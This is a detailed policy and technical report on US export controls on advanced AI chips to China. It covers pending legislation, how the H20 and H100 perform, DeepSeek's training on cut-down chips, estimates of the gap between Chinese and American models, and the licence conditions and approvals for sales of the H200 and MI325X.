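The amendment would loosen one control. American companies could ship chips to their own data centres in most other countries without a licence if they met security standards and kept most of their computing power in the United States.

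### Tracking chips, serving Americans first and restricting tools

The Chip Security Act targets smuggling. It would make the Commerce Department require businesses to track their exported advanced AI chips, or else monitor stocks of them, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China in Must-Pass*. The Center for a New American Security recommended location checks in 2025; its median estimate was that smugglers had taken 140,000 chips into China in 2024. Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he believed computers containing Nvidia chips were still being smuggled into China, Mollman and Feldman reported. Tracking could show that a chip registered in Malaysia had moved to Shenzhen, but not that a customer in Shenzhen was using it remotely while it stayed in Malaysia.

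*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act, Banks's bill to put American customers first, from the fiscal 2026 defence law after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing. The act is not among the three chip measures in the 2027 bill. Mast's June amendment would keep part of the idea by requiring BIS to certify that a sale would not reduce the supply of chips for Americans.

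The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines, especially those from ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Faisal reports that partner governments would have 150 days to bring their controls into line with America's. Negotiators replaced a complete ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that McGuire said the bill would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several critical tools that China can now buy.

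### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than half a century, so sponsors of other bills try to attach them to it. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that lawmakers moved to add the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts in July 2026, and that Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains. The House passed its version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212. Most Democrats voted against it because of the war in Iran, according to Lee (2026) in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how much support the chip measures have.

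On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the three measures. The Business Times attributes the measures' momentum to criticism of Huang and doubts about whether Nvidia's leadership had complied with export controls. That scandal seems to have helped the bills more than any new evidence about the chips did.

The final text, released on 8 December, included all three measures. McGuire said it would ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The June amendment's ban had no end date. As of 9 December neither house had voted on the final text, though The Business Times expected Congress to pass it within days. It would then need the President's signature.

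### Where the two views part

Huang and Mast both want the United States to stay ahead in AI. Their supporters disagree mainly on five questions:

1. **Do cut-down chips hold back AI development?** Supporters of sales think that weaker and older chips leave the American lead intact. Their opponents think that enough of them could erase it.
2. **Do licence terms limit who gets the chips?** Kessler relies on customer checks and conditions that Pottinger considers close to unenforceable.
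3. **Do exemptions for chip factories and their tools weaken the controls?** They keep American and allied suppliers in business, but they may also help China to make the chips it cannot buy.
4. **Do American sales slow China's own chip industry?** Huang thinks they take customers away from Huawei. Mast's side thinks that Beijing will support Huawei either way.
5. **Can buyers rent the same computing power abroad?** If they can, a ban on sales achieves much less. One side could take that as a reason to allow the sales, and the other as a reason to restrict the renting.

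## Do cut-down chips hold back AI development?

Nvidia reduced the speed of the links between chips on the H800 and the computing speed of the H20. Training a model, which means adjusting its weights over trillions of words of text, depends mainly on those two speeds. Running the trained model to answer users often depends more on memory bandwidth, which Nvidia kept on the H800 and raised on the H20.

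### Waiting for memory

To run a model, a chip fetches weights from memory and multiplies them, and the slower of these two steps limits its speed. Engineers measure the balance between them as the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches. Every chip has a break-even point, equal to its peak computing speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that point, the arithmetic units are idle some of the time because memory is too slow, and above it, faster memory would not help. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) puts the break-even point of Nvidia's H200 at about 206 operations per byte.

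Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model can process all the tokens of a user's prompt together, so the chip uses each weight many times per fetch. But the model writes its reply one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the weights again for each token. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), writing for a single user takes only one or two operations per byte fetched. An H200 therefore leaves about 99 per cent of its arithmetic capacity idle during this work.

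In the H200 study, lowering the chip's clock speed slowed prompt processing, but during text generation memory limited the main matrix multiplications at every speed tested. Nvidia made a similar but permanent cut to the H20's computing power.

Training is more like reading a prompt, because the chip processes text in bulk and uses each weight many times per fetch from memory. It also depends more on the links between chips, because no single chip can hold a large model and all the extra numbers that training produces.

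### The H20 and H100 on the same model

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of 8 bits each, or 70 GB, and the chip reads all of them once per token. For a single user, memory bandwidth sets these upper limits:

H20: 4,000 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 GB/s ÷ 70 GB ≈ 48 tokens a second

The H20 comes out 19 per cent faster, with less than a sixth of the H100's computing speed.

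Companies rarely run a chip for one user, though. They group requests, so that one fetch of the weights produces a token for everyone in the group. Total output then rises with the number of users until the chip's arithmetic speed limits it. A token takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion here. The H20 can perform 296 trillion operations a second, so it can produce at most about 2,110 tokens a second in total, which it reaches with 37 users. The H100's maximum is about 14,100, which it reaches with about 295 users.

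| Users at once | H20, total tokens a second | H100, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 32 | 1,830 | 1,530 |
| 64 | 2,110 | 3,060 |
| 256 | 2,110 | 12,250 |

The H100 overtakes at about 45 users. With 256 it is nearly six times as fast.

This calculation understates the H20's relative performance because it leaves out the separate record of each user's conversation that a chip must also store and fetch. After loading the weights, the H20 has 26 GB left for those records and the H100 only 10 GB, so with long conversations an H100 could run out of memory well before it reaches 256 users. Operators avoid this by spreading a model over several chips.

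The H100 processes long prompts faster than the H20. Processing 10,000 tokens takes at least 1,400 trillion operations, or about 4.7 seconds on an H20 and 0.7 seconds on an H100. A customer who uses AI to search through documents or computer code would notice the difference.

Real chips fall short of these limits. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed models of 7 to 8 billion weights generating text for one user. The H100 reached only 19 to 31 per cent of the speed its memory bandwidth would allow, while the L4, a small Nvidia chip with much slower memory, reached 35 to 81 per cent. Fixed delays presumably take up a larger share of the time when the memory is fast. The study did not test the H20, but the same delays would probably reduce its 19 per cent lead, at least on small models.

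Figures from a working service are more useful for judging the H20. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports the speeds of DeepSeek's H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as the H100. Each chip read about 4,030 new prompt tokens a second, or wrote 1,850. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion weights per token, so reading took roughly 298 trillion operations a second and writing took 137 trillion. An H20 could not have matched the reading speed even at its theoretical peak, but writing would have needed less than half of that peak. DeepSeek already runs the two jobs on separate groups of chips, so a company in its position could use H20s for writing and save its stronger chips for reading and training.

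### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case from that period of a strong model trained on cut-down chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the main training run used 2,048 H800s, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took less than two months. On DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as leading closed models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

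| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Teaching the model to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (adjusting how it answers) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek stated that the total covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data, but news coverage often treated it as the price of building V3. The $2 is also an assumed rental price, so the total doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026), Cunningham estimates that a final run may use a fifth or less of a project's total computing. If that was true of V3, the project took at least 14 million chip-hours.

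The H800's weak point was its slowed link to other chips in the same server, which DeepSeek's engineers described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) as a challenge for demanding work. V3's design made the problem worse because it is a "mixture-of-experts" model, which sends each token to a few of its many specialised parts, or experts, and DeepSeek had spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers. Without countermeasures, the chips would have spent about as much time communicating as computing.

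DeepSeek dealt with this mostly in software. Its scheduling method, DualPipe, pairs two tasks so that a chip computes on one while data for the other is in transit. The engineers sent each token to at most four servers. They also avoided tensor parallelism, which splits a single multiplication among several chips and needs very fast links. They did most of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. In trials on smaller models, the switch to 8-bit numbers changed the training error by less than 0.25 per cent.

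DeepSeek reported that these methods hid nearly all of the communication time, but they kept 20 of the H800's 132 processing blocks busy moving data. DeepSeek might have needed some of those blocks for this on H100s too. By its figures, the weakened link was still about three times as fast as the network between servers, and that network would have been a bottleneck with either chip.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse and took 30.84 million H100-hours to train, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3. Nearly all of the difference comes from the models' design, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token, 11 times as many as V3, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. DeepSeek therefore got about as much useful arithmetic from each H800-hour as Meta got from each H100-hour. DeepSeek should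 perhaps have got more, because its 8-bit arithmetic was faster, and slow communication between chips may explain some of the shortfall.

DeepSeek's figures are at least plausible, though some people have doubted them. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations in total for V3. Over the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, each H800 would have averaged about 343 trillion operations a second, which is 17 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

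By the same calculation, the H20's cut would have slowed training more than the H800's. An H20 peaks at 296 trillion operations a second, so even a perfectly efficient one would have been slower than DeepSeek's H800s were in practice. The main run would have taken at least 3.1 million chip-hours on H20s, and nearly 18 million if they, like the H800s, had reached only 17 per cent of their peak. The true figure is probably between the two, because the H20 has ample memory and fast links for such a slow chip. DeepSeek could have trained V3 on H20s, but it would have needed more chips or more time, perhaps several times as much.

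So the H800 did little to hold DeepSeek back, which supports BIS's 2023 decision to drop link speed from its test. The H20 limits this kind of training much more.

### What DeepSeek says it lacks

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has complained for years about access to advanced chips. In a 2024 interview he said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

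DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, went into more detail at a 2026 meeting with investors, and a transcript leaked that July. According to minutes described in Zhang's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he said China's biggest gap with the United States was in resources. Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* that he put China 6 to 18 months behind, mainly for lack of computing power.

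*DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026), from the Chinese news site 界面新闻, contains longer extracts. In them Liang says that DeepSeek believes in making models bigger and that only a shortage of computing power stops it. He says Chinese companies are nowhere near the limits of scale that Silicon Valley may talk about reaching. With less computing power, he says, his researchers can run fewer experiments and so learn less, and he blames the gap in talent on this too.

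DeepSeek's fleet was equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, and much of it had arrived in the previous two months, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*.

These statements call for some caution because Bloomberg had not verified the transcript (Fortune, 2026), and a founder raising money has a reason to say that money for more chips would fix his problems. Still, Liang had made the same complaint two years earlier, when DeepSeek was not looking for investors.

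He also said, in an unofficial translation by the consultancy Momentum Works, that the gap in post-training comes mainly from high-quality labelled data, which people have to write or check. American companies started earlier, and he thought that neither more money nor more chips would let DeepSeek catch up faster. He expected Chinese companies to have largely solved the problem within a year.

### The chips behind the models of 2026

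Chinese developers have disclosed less about their chips since V3. When DeepSeek previewed its V4 model in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had been used for some of the training (The Jakarta Post, 2026). Huawei did not say which part, and Cunningham points out that they could have been used for the main run or only for the much lighter work afterwards. He thinks DeepSeek and Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, still reserve Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

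Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, gave more detail, saying it had trained LongCat 2.0 on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips and over 35 trillion tokens. Cunningham estimates that this took about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as V3 took, and finds the account technically plausible. But he ranks the model around Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, well below the best American ones.

After the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* concluded that Chinese companies still did most of their frontier training abroad, on partners' Blackwell-class chips. If so, many of the best Chinese models of 2026 are weak evidence of what a developer can do with an H20.

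Changes in how models are developed have also made the H20 more useful. Post-training took 0.2 per cent of V3's chip-hours. Developers now do much more post-training through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a problem many times and learns from the successful attempts. Cunningham notes that most of this time goes on generating the attempts, for which memory bandwidth often matters more than computing speed. A limit on computing speed alone therefore restricts a smaller part of AI development than it did in 2023. The government's letters of April 2025, which added a limit on memory bandwidth, are better suited to restricting the newer methods.

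### Computing power in China and the United States

The research group Epoch AI uses customs records and Chinese production figures to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI separately estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's leading AI computing power at the end of 2025, a share that had fallen over time. The first estimate counts chips by location and the second by owner, so they need not match.

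Smuggling makes both figures less certain. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought China computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's total.

Such totals also undervalue the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts usually convert chips into H100 equivalents by comparing their peak speeds on 8-bit numbers. On that scale, a million H20s count as about 150,000 H100s, but on a scale based on memory bandwidth they would count as nearly 1.2 million. Neither scale is right for every purpose, but the usual one is a better measure of China's ability to train models than of its ability to run them.

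A country's total computing power is also a poor guide to what one company can use. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably does not go to the leading developers. Liang complained that too many Chinese companies were building large models and dividing the chips among them, compared with only about three companies building such models in the United States. If his company, DeepSeek, had the equivalent of 20,000 H100s, that was around 1 per cent of the Chinese total that Epoch AI's estimates imply. China could presumably train larger models with its existing chips if fewer companies shared them.

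RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, but argued that America's larger stock of chips would still matter a great deal. A company needs a limited number of chips to train one good model, but far more to run millions of copies of it for customers. On this view, controls can limit how widely China uses AI even if Chinese models are nearly as good. Chinese models fell slightly short of RAND's forecast.

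### How far behind Chinese models are

Most recent measurements compare closed models with open (or open-weight) ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) finds when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on an index that combines several tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, was 95 days behind when it was released, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025.

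Those numbers suggest that China is catching up, but they were measured just after Chinese companies' releases. By 3 December 2026, a month after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model was 93 days behind. An average over time avoids this problem, and Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026.

The measured lag also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models lag by four to six months on nine public tests but by eight to ten months on eight tests with private questions. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so I expect the private tests to be more reliable.

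The gap is smaller when measured by users' preferences. On the Arena leaderboard, users choose between two anonymous answers. In March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503 and ByteDance's scored 1,464, according to The Next Web's (2026) report on Stanford's annual AI Index. A 39-point lead means users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time.

All these comparisons use models that the public can try. Raschka notes that American companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, and some keep their best models closed.

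### From the gap to the limits

A lag of three or four months proves neither that the limits have failed nor that they are what keeps China behind, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be if Chinese companies could buy any chip they liked. Those models might be level with American ones, ahead of them, or still a few months behind.

A developer can trail the best models for reasons other than a shortage of chips. Amazon can buy any chip on the market, and Epoch AI lists it among five companies that together hold about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Yet its open model, Ergo, was 175 days behind the best models when it came out on 1 December 2026, nearly three times as far behind as Kimi K3.1 Pro was at its release. Amazon may have cared more about making Ergo cheap to run than about matching the best models.

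Efficiency is one reason the gap is hard to interpret. V3 shows that good design can replace a lot of computing power, and supporters of sales sometimes conclude that controls are pointless, or that they taught Chinese engineers to be frugal. Some of DeepSeek's choices, such as avoiding tensor parallelism, were responses to the H800. But DeepSeek had already tested V3's basic design in its previous model, and a mixture-of-experts model saves money on any chip. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could apply them to their far larger fleets of chips and keep their advantage.

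Distillation can make the gap between Chinese and American models look smaller than the difference in computing power suggests. A developer distils a model by training it on the answers of a stronger one, which takes much less computing than developing the same abilities from scratch. DeepSeek did this openly with V3, using one of its own R1 models as the teacher. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence DeepSeek had also distilled OpenAI's models. If Chinese companies learn partly from American models, they can stay only a few months behind with far fewer chips, but they would find it harder to take the lead.

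Chips that exceed the export limits also make it harder to judge the effect of cut-down chips. A model trained on smuggled H100s, or on Blackwells in a data centre abroad, may be excellent even if the H20 is a bad chip for training. Its quality would then be evidence about enforcement and remote access, but almost no evidence about where BIS should set a limit on computing speed.

V3 is better evidence than any later model because DeepSeek disclosed which chips it used, how many, and for how many hours. It shows that slowing only the links between chips barely slowed a skilled team. For the H20, the best evidence is still arithmetic, which puts it several times slower than an H100 at training but roughly as good at generating text for small groups of users. DeepSeek's next models may provide a better test. If most of its computing power did arrive in mid-2026, and its models now gain on the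 American ones without a big change in method, Liang was probably right that a lack of computing power had been holding him back.

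## Do licence terms limit who gets the chips?

Kessler's case for selling the H200 depends on the conditions attached to each licence, and Pottinger thinks nobody can enforce them in China. In 2025 the US government licensed Nvidia's H20 on terms it never published, and in 2026 it licensed the H200 under a published rule with a long list of conditions. A congressional committee has since released records of what BIS approved.

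### The H20 licences of 2025

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and five days later it said the requirement would last indefinitely. It justified the requirement by saying that buyers might use the chips in a Chinese supercomputer or divert them to one. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter and could not ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to write off $5.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments, but the final charge was $4.5 billion because it could reuse some materials.

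On 14 July Nvidia announced that officials had promised to grant the licences after all. The chip had not changed since April. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to the trade talks over rare earth magnets.

BIS issued the first licences in early August. On 11 August President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling the H20 and the MI308 in China. He said he had asked for 20 per cent and Huang had negotiated it down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that officials expected 15 per cent or more but had not published any regulation requiring it.

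The arrangement could not have raised much money. Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, so a 15 per cent share would be about $7.5 million. The case is also a poor test of whether licences limit who gets chips. Neither BIS nor Nvidia named the licensed buyers, and Nvidia had sold most of its H20s before April 2025, while ordinary Chinese companies could still buy them without a licence.

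### Whether the government can charge for a licence

One of the two legal objections to the 15 per cent arrangement was that the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court applied that clause and held that exporters did not have to pay a harbour charge, because it depended on the value of their cargo and not on how much they used the port. A share of sales revenue has the same defect, since it also depends on the value of the goods.

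The government could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but that is a weak defence if the alternative was no licence. It could also argue that TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so an H20 can be shipped to China without being exported from an American state. This seems to me the government's best argument on the constitutional point.

It does not answer the other objection, that the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee in connection with a licence application, wherever the goods are. The government would have to show that the payment was separate from the licence, and Trump's account of the bargaining makes that hard to show.

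No court has ruled on the arrangement. Nvidia and AMD had the clearest grounds to sue, but they would rather keep 85 per cent of the revenue from their Chinese sales than lose the licences.

### The conditions for the H200

Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of the H200 to China. He had concluded that the risk was lower because Huawei already offered systems with comparable performance, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025). Officials considered options ranging from selling China no AI chips to selling it everything.

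The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule published on 15 January 2026 covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, is roughly a quarter below both limits. BIS counts the bandwidth to all of a chip's memory, including ordinary memory outside its package, so a designer cannot get under the limit by moving memory out of the package.

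To qualify for case-by-case review, an exporter must also meet these conditions:

| Condition | What the exporter must do |
|---|---|
| Route | Export the chips from the United States |
| Volume | Show that exports to China and Macau will not exceed half of American sales of the same chip |
| American supply | Certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them |
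| Testing | Have an independent American laboratory check every shipment |
| End use | Confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no party to the sale is on the Entity List |
| Customer screening | Submit the buyer's procedures for checking who uses the chips |
| Remote users | List the intended cloud customers from China and seven other places |
| Trained models | Verify that a buyer renting out the chips will restrict who gets models trained on them |
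| Security | Describe the physical security at the buyer's site |

An exporter that meets all of them gets a review, which can still end in refusal.

A presumption of denial still applies to chips sent straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, chips transferred from one Chinese company to another, and chips for a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad. ByteDance might therefore get a licence to use H200s in Shanghai, but BIS would probably refuse one for its data centre in Malaysia. The restriction on transfers does more than most of the other terms to limit who ends up with the chips, provided that BIS finds out about the transfers.

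The volume cap is half of a chip's American sales, measured in total TPP from the first such sale until the date of the application. A new chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no American sales, so its cap would be zero and it could not qualify by this route. BIS's summary of the rule also limits the route to chips that were on sale in the United States when the rule was published, but the operative text does not repeat that date.

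Read literally, the condition on American supply would block almost every sale while TSMC is short of capacity. The H200 and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips use closely related manufacturing processes, so capacity used for one could usually be used for the other. BIS must have either read the condition loosely or accepted that the chips came from existing stock or spare capacity.

**Testing.** The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in the sale, and it may test a sample instead of every chip. Testing guards well against a seller that ships faster chips than it declared, but it does not affect who uses them afterwards.

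**Remote users.** A large Chinese cloud company may have many thousands of customers, nearly all of them in China. A list of them in the licence application would soon be out of date. BIS relies on the cloud company to screen out military customers, and the exporter passes on the company's description of that screening.

**Trained models.** A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's permission to give the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user the licence does not name. Alibaba rents out computing power and publishes many of its models for anyone to download, so on a plain reading it would need permission to publish a model trained on licensed H200s. That would be a severe restriction if BIS enforced it, but outsiders cannot see which chips Alibaba used to train a published model.

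### How the 25 per cent tariff works

Trump wanted a quarter of the H200 revenue, and this time the government collects it through an import duty, a more conventional method. TSMC makes each chip in Taiwan, and the seller ships it to the United States for laboratory testing before sending it on to China. As Tom's Hardware explains, customs charges a 25 per cent duty when the chip enters the country. Requiring the chips to be exported from the United States therefore allows the government to both test and tax them.

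Trump imposed the duty in January 2026 under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. He exempted chips for American data centres and most other domestic uses, so the duty fell mainly on chips bound for China. Importers can often reclaim duty on goods they re-export, but they cannot reclaim this duty. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the duty on the $2.4 billion of licensed chips that Nvidia sold to China in one quarter of 2026 would have been about $600 million.

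This payment is more legally secure than the 15 per cent arrangement. It is an import duty in form, so the constitutional ban on export taxes does not obviously apply, and a customs duty is not a licence fee. A challenger could argue that the duty is an export tax in practice, because the chips enter the country only to be re-exported. It is also hard to see how importing a chip for a few days threatens national security. The government can also no longer argue that the chips came from Taiwan, because they now leave from an American state.

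### What BIS approved

The Export Control Reform Act lets Congress release confidential licence applications when secrecy would harm the national interest. The House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired by Brian Mast, voted to do so on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes this as the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

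Companies had asked to sell 3,444,160 chips to China, according to the records. BIS approved 21 applications covering 879,868 chips, or 25.5 per cent of the number requested. Nvidia accounted for 579,868 of the approved chips and AMD for 300,000. Every approval was marked "Approved, not shipped" as of 11 May.

Two models account for most or all of the approvals, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,832, because it is an H100 with more and faster memory. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900. In H100 equivalents:

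H200: 579,868 × 15,832 ÷ 15,832 = 579,868

MI325X: 300,000 × 20,900 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 396,000

Total: about 976,000

The true figure is lower if some of the chips were weaker models. Measured by memory bandwidth instead, the same chips equal about 1.37 million H100s, so they would be even more useful for running models than for training them.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. Full delivery of the approved chips would have increased that stock by about half. The approvals may still be small for Nvidia's investors. Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon said they were "not that many" and called H200 shipments to China a rounding error compared with the size of the market, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

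Rasgon also took the approval of one chip in four as a sign that BIS was not approving everything "willy nilly". The volume cap alone could explain much of the low approval rate. To sell all 3.4 million chips, Nvidia and AMD would have needed American sales of nearly 6.9 million of the same models. By Huang's figures, Nvidia had sold only about four million Hopper chips of all kinds worldwide by October 2025. Several distributors may also have applied to supply the same buyer, which would inflate the total requested. BIS told CNBC that Congress had also received information on denials, but the committee's headline figures do not separate the remaining 2.6 million chips into those BIS refused and those still awaiting a decision.

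For 300,000 MI325Xs to fit under the cap, AMD would have needed to sell at least 600,000 of them in the United States. At an assumed $15,000 each, those would have cost $9 billion, but AMD's revenue from all its AI chips was a little over $5 billion in 2024. AMD does not publish sales by model, so its US sales of the MI325X may have been higher than I would guess. The approvals may also have included other chips. If neither is true, BIS did not apply the cap as written.

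### From approval to delivery

For months the approvals led to no deliveries. On 24 February David Peters, who runs export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China (Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms* reports that by mid-May BIS had cleared sales to about ten companies, including ByteDance, JD.com and the distributors Lenovo and Foxconn, but none had received any chips. The Chinese government had told its technology companies to wait.

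Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that BIS had cleared more buyers by July. Quaggin (2026) made clear in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* that Kessler was counting both mainland China and Hong Kong when he told Congress that month that "very few" H200s had shipped.

Deliveries picked up in August, when China began approving imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*, 2026). Most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). That meant keeping them in Hong Kong, which does not have enough power to run them (Tom's Hardware, *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China,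 ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*).

Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. At the Chinese price of about $27,000 per H200 that Reuters had reported earlier, that would be about 89,000 chips. If Kessler's figure of $10 billion for the H200 licences covered all of Nvidia's approved chips, the price would be nearer $17,000 and the number sold about 139,000. On these estimates, Nvidia delivered between 15 and 24 per cent of what BIS had approved by May.

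Those figures are hard to reconcile with a Reuters report in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland (cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). If Nvidia had sold that many for $2.4 billion, each would have cost only $4,000. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sales. But I suspect the 600,000 were chips buyers were entitled to rather than chips in warehouses, because the number is so close to the 579,868 Nvidia chips in the licence records.

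Nvidia announced its halt on 17 November, and nothing in the December hearing suggested that it had resumed shipping. For most of the year, then, Beijing's import policy limited deliveries far more than BIS's conditions did. The American terms have never been tested on deliveries at the scale BIS approved.

### The approved buyers

Four of the approved companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026):

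| Company | Chips approved | Share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Total | 272,000 | 30.9% |

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, called the total "astonishing" and said it cast doubt on whether the Commerce Department had done any serious security review.

The dates weaken part of his criticism. Tencent had been on the Pentagon's list since January 2025, so BIS knew about that listing when it approved Tencent's amount, the largest of the four. Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the 2025 list. Bloomberg Law reported that some recipients were added only after BIS had cleared their licences, presumably some of these three. BIS could still have anticipated some of the additions, because press reports in November 2025 said the Pentagon had already concluded that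 all three companies belonged on the list.

The list also has a different legal purpose, which is to restrict the Pentagon's own purchasing rather than to forbid exports. Its definition of a military company includes companies that contribute to military-civil fusion, whereas BIS asks whether a buyer is part of the armed forces or security services, or does work intended to support military uses. The Pentagon can therefore list Tencent as a military company while BIS accepts it as a civilian customer. Tencent and Alibaba deny that they are military companies.

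BIS's narrower test makes its ban on military buyers fairly easy to satisfy, because a Chinese army unit would not apply openly for an American licence. The difficult cases are large civilian companies with some military customers, and BIS approved several of them.

Mast was more worried about Maginfra and New Matrix, two little-known installers that Nvidia had named in its applications and that were to help supply the chips to other Chinese companies. The committee suspects they are fronts for smuggling. Mast called them fake and said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them. *The New York Times* had reported earlier in November that the Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. The newspaper found that New Matrix had an empty office in Beijing and ties to Wise Road, an investment firm on the Entity List, according to Times of AI's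 *NYT* (2026). Neither installer replied to CNBC.

An empty office is a bad sign at a company that is supposed to handle thousands of valuable chips, but it does not prove smuggling. None of the approved chips had shipped when the records were compiled, and nobody has shown that either company diverted a licensed chip later.

However, the approval of New Matrix shows a weakness in the licence conditions, which focus on the final buyer and its cloud customers. An installer in between must not be on the Entity List, but it can have ties to a listed company. BIS's affiliates rule would have extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but BIS suspended it two months before publishing the H200 rule. It is unclear whether Wise Road owned enough of New Matrix for the affiliates rule to apply.

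Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Because the rating never varies, it does not help officials decide which buyers to check.

### Checks inside China

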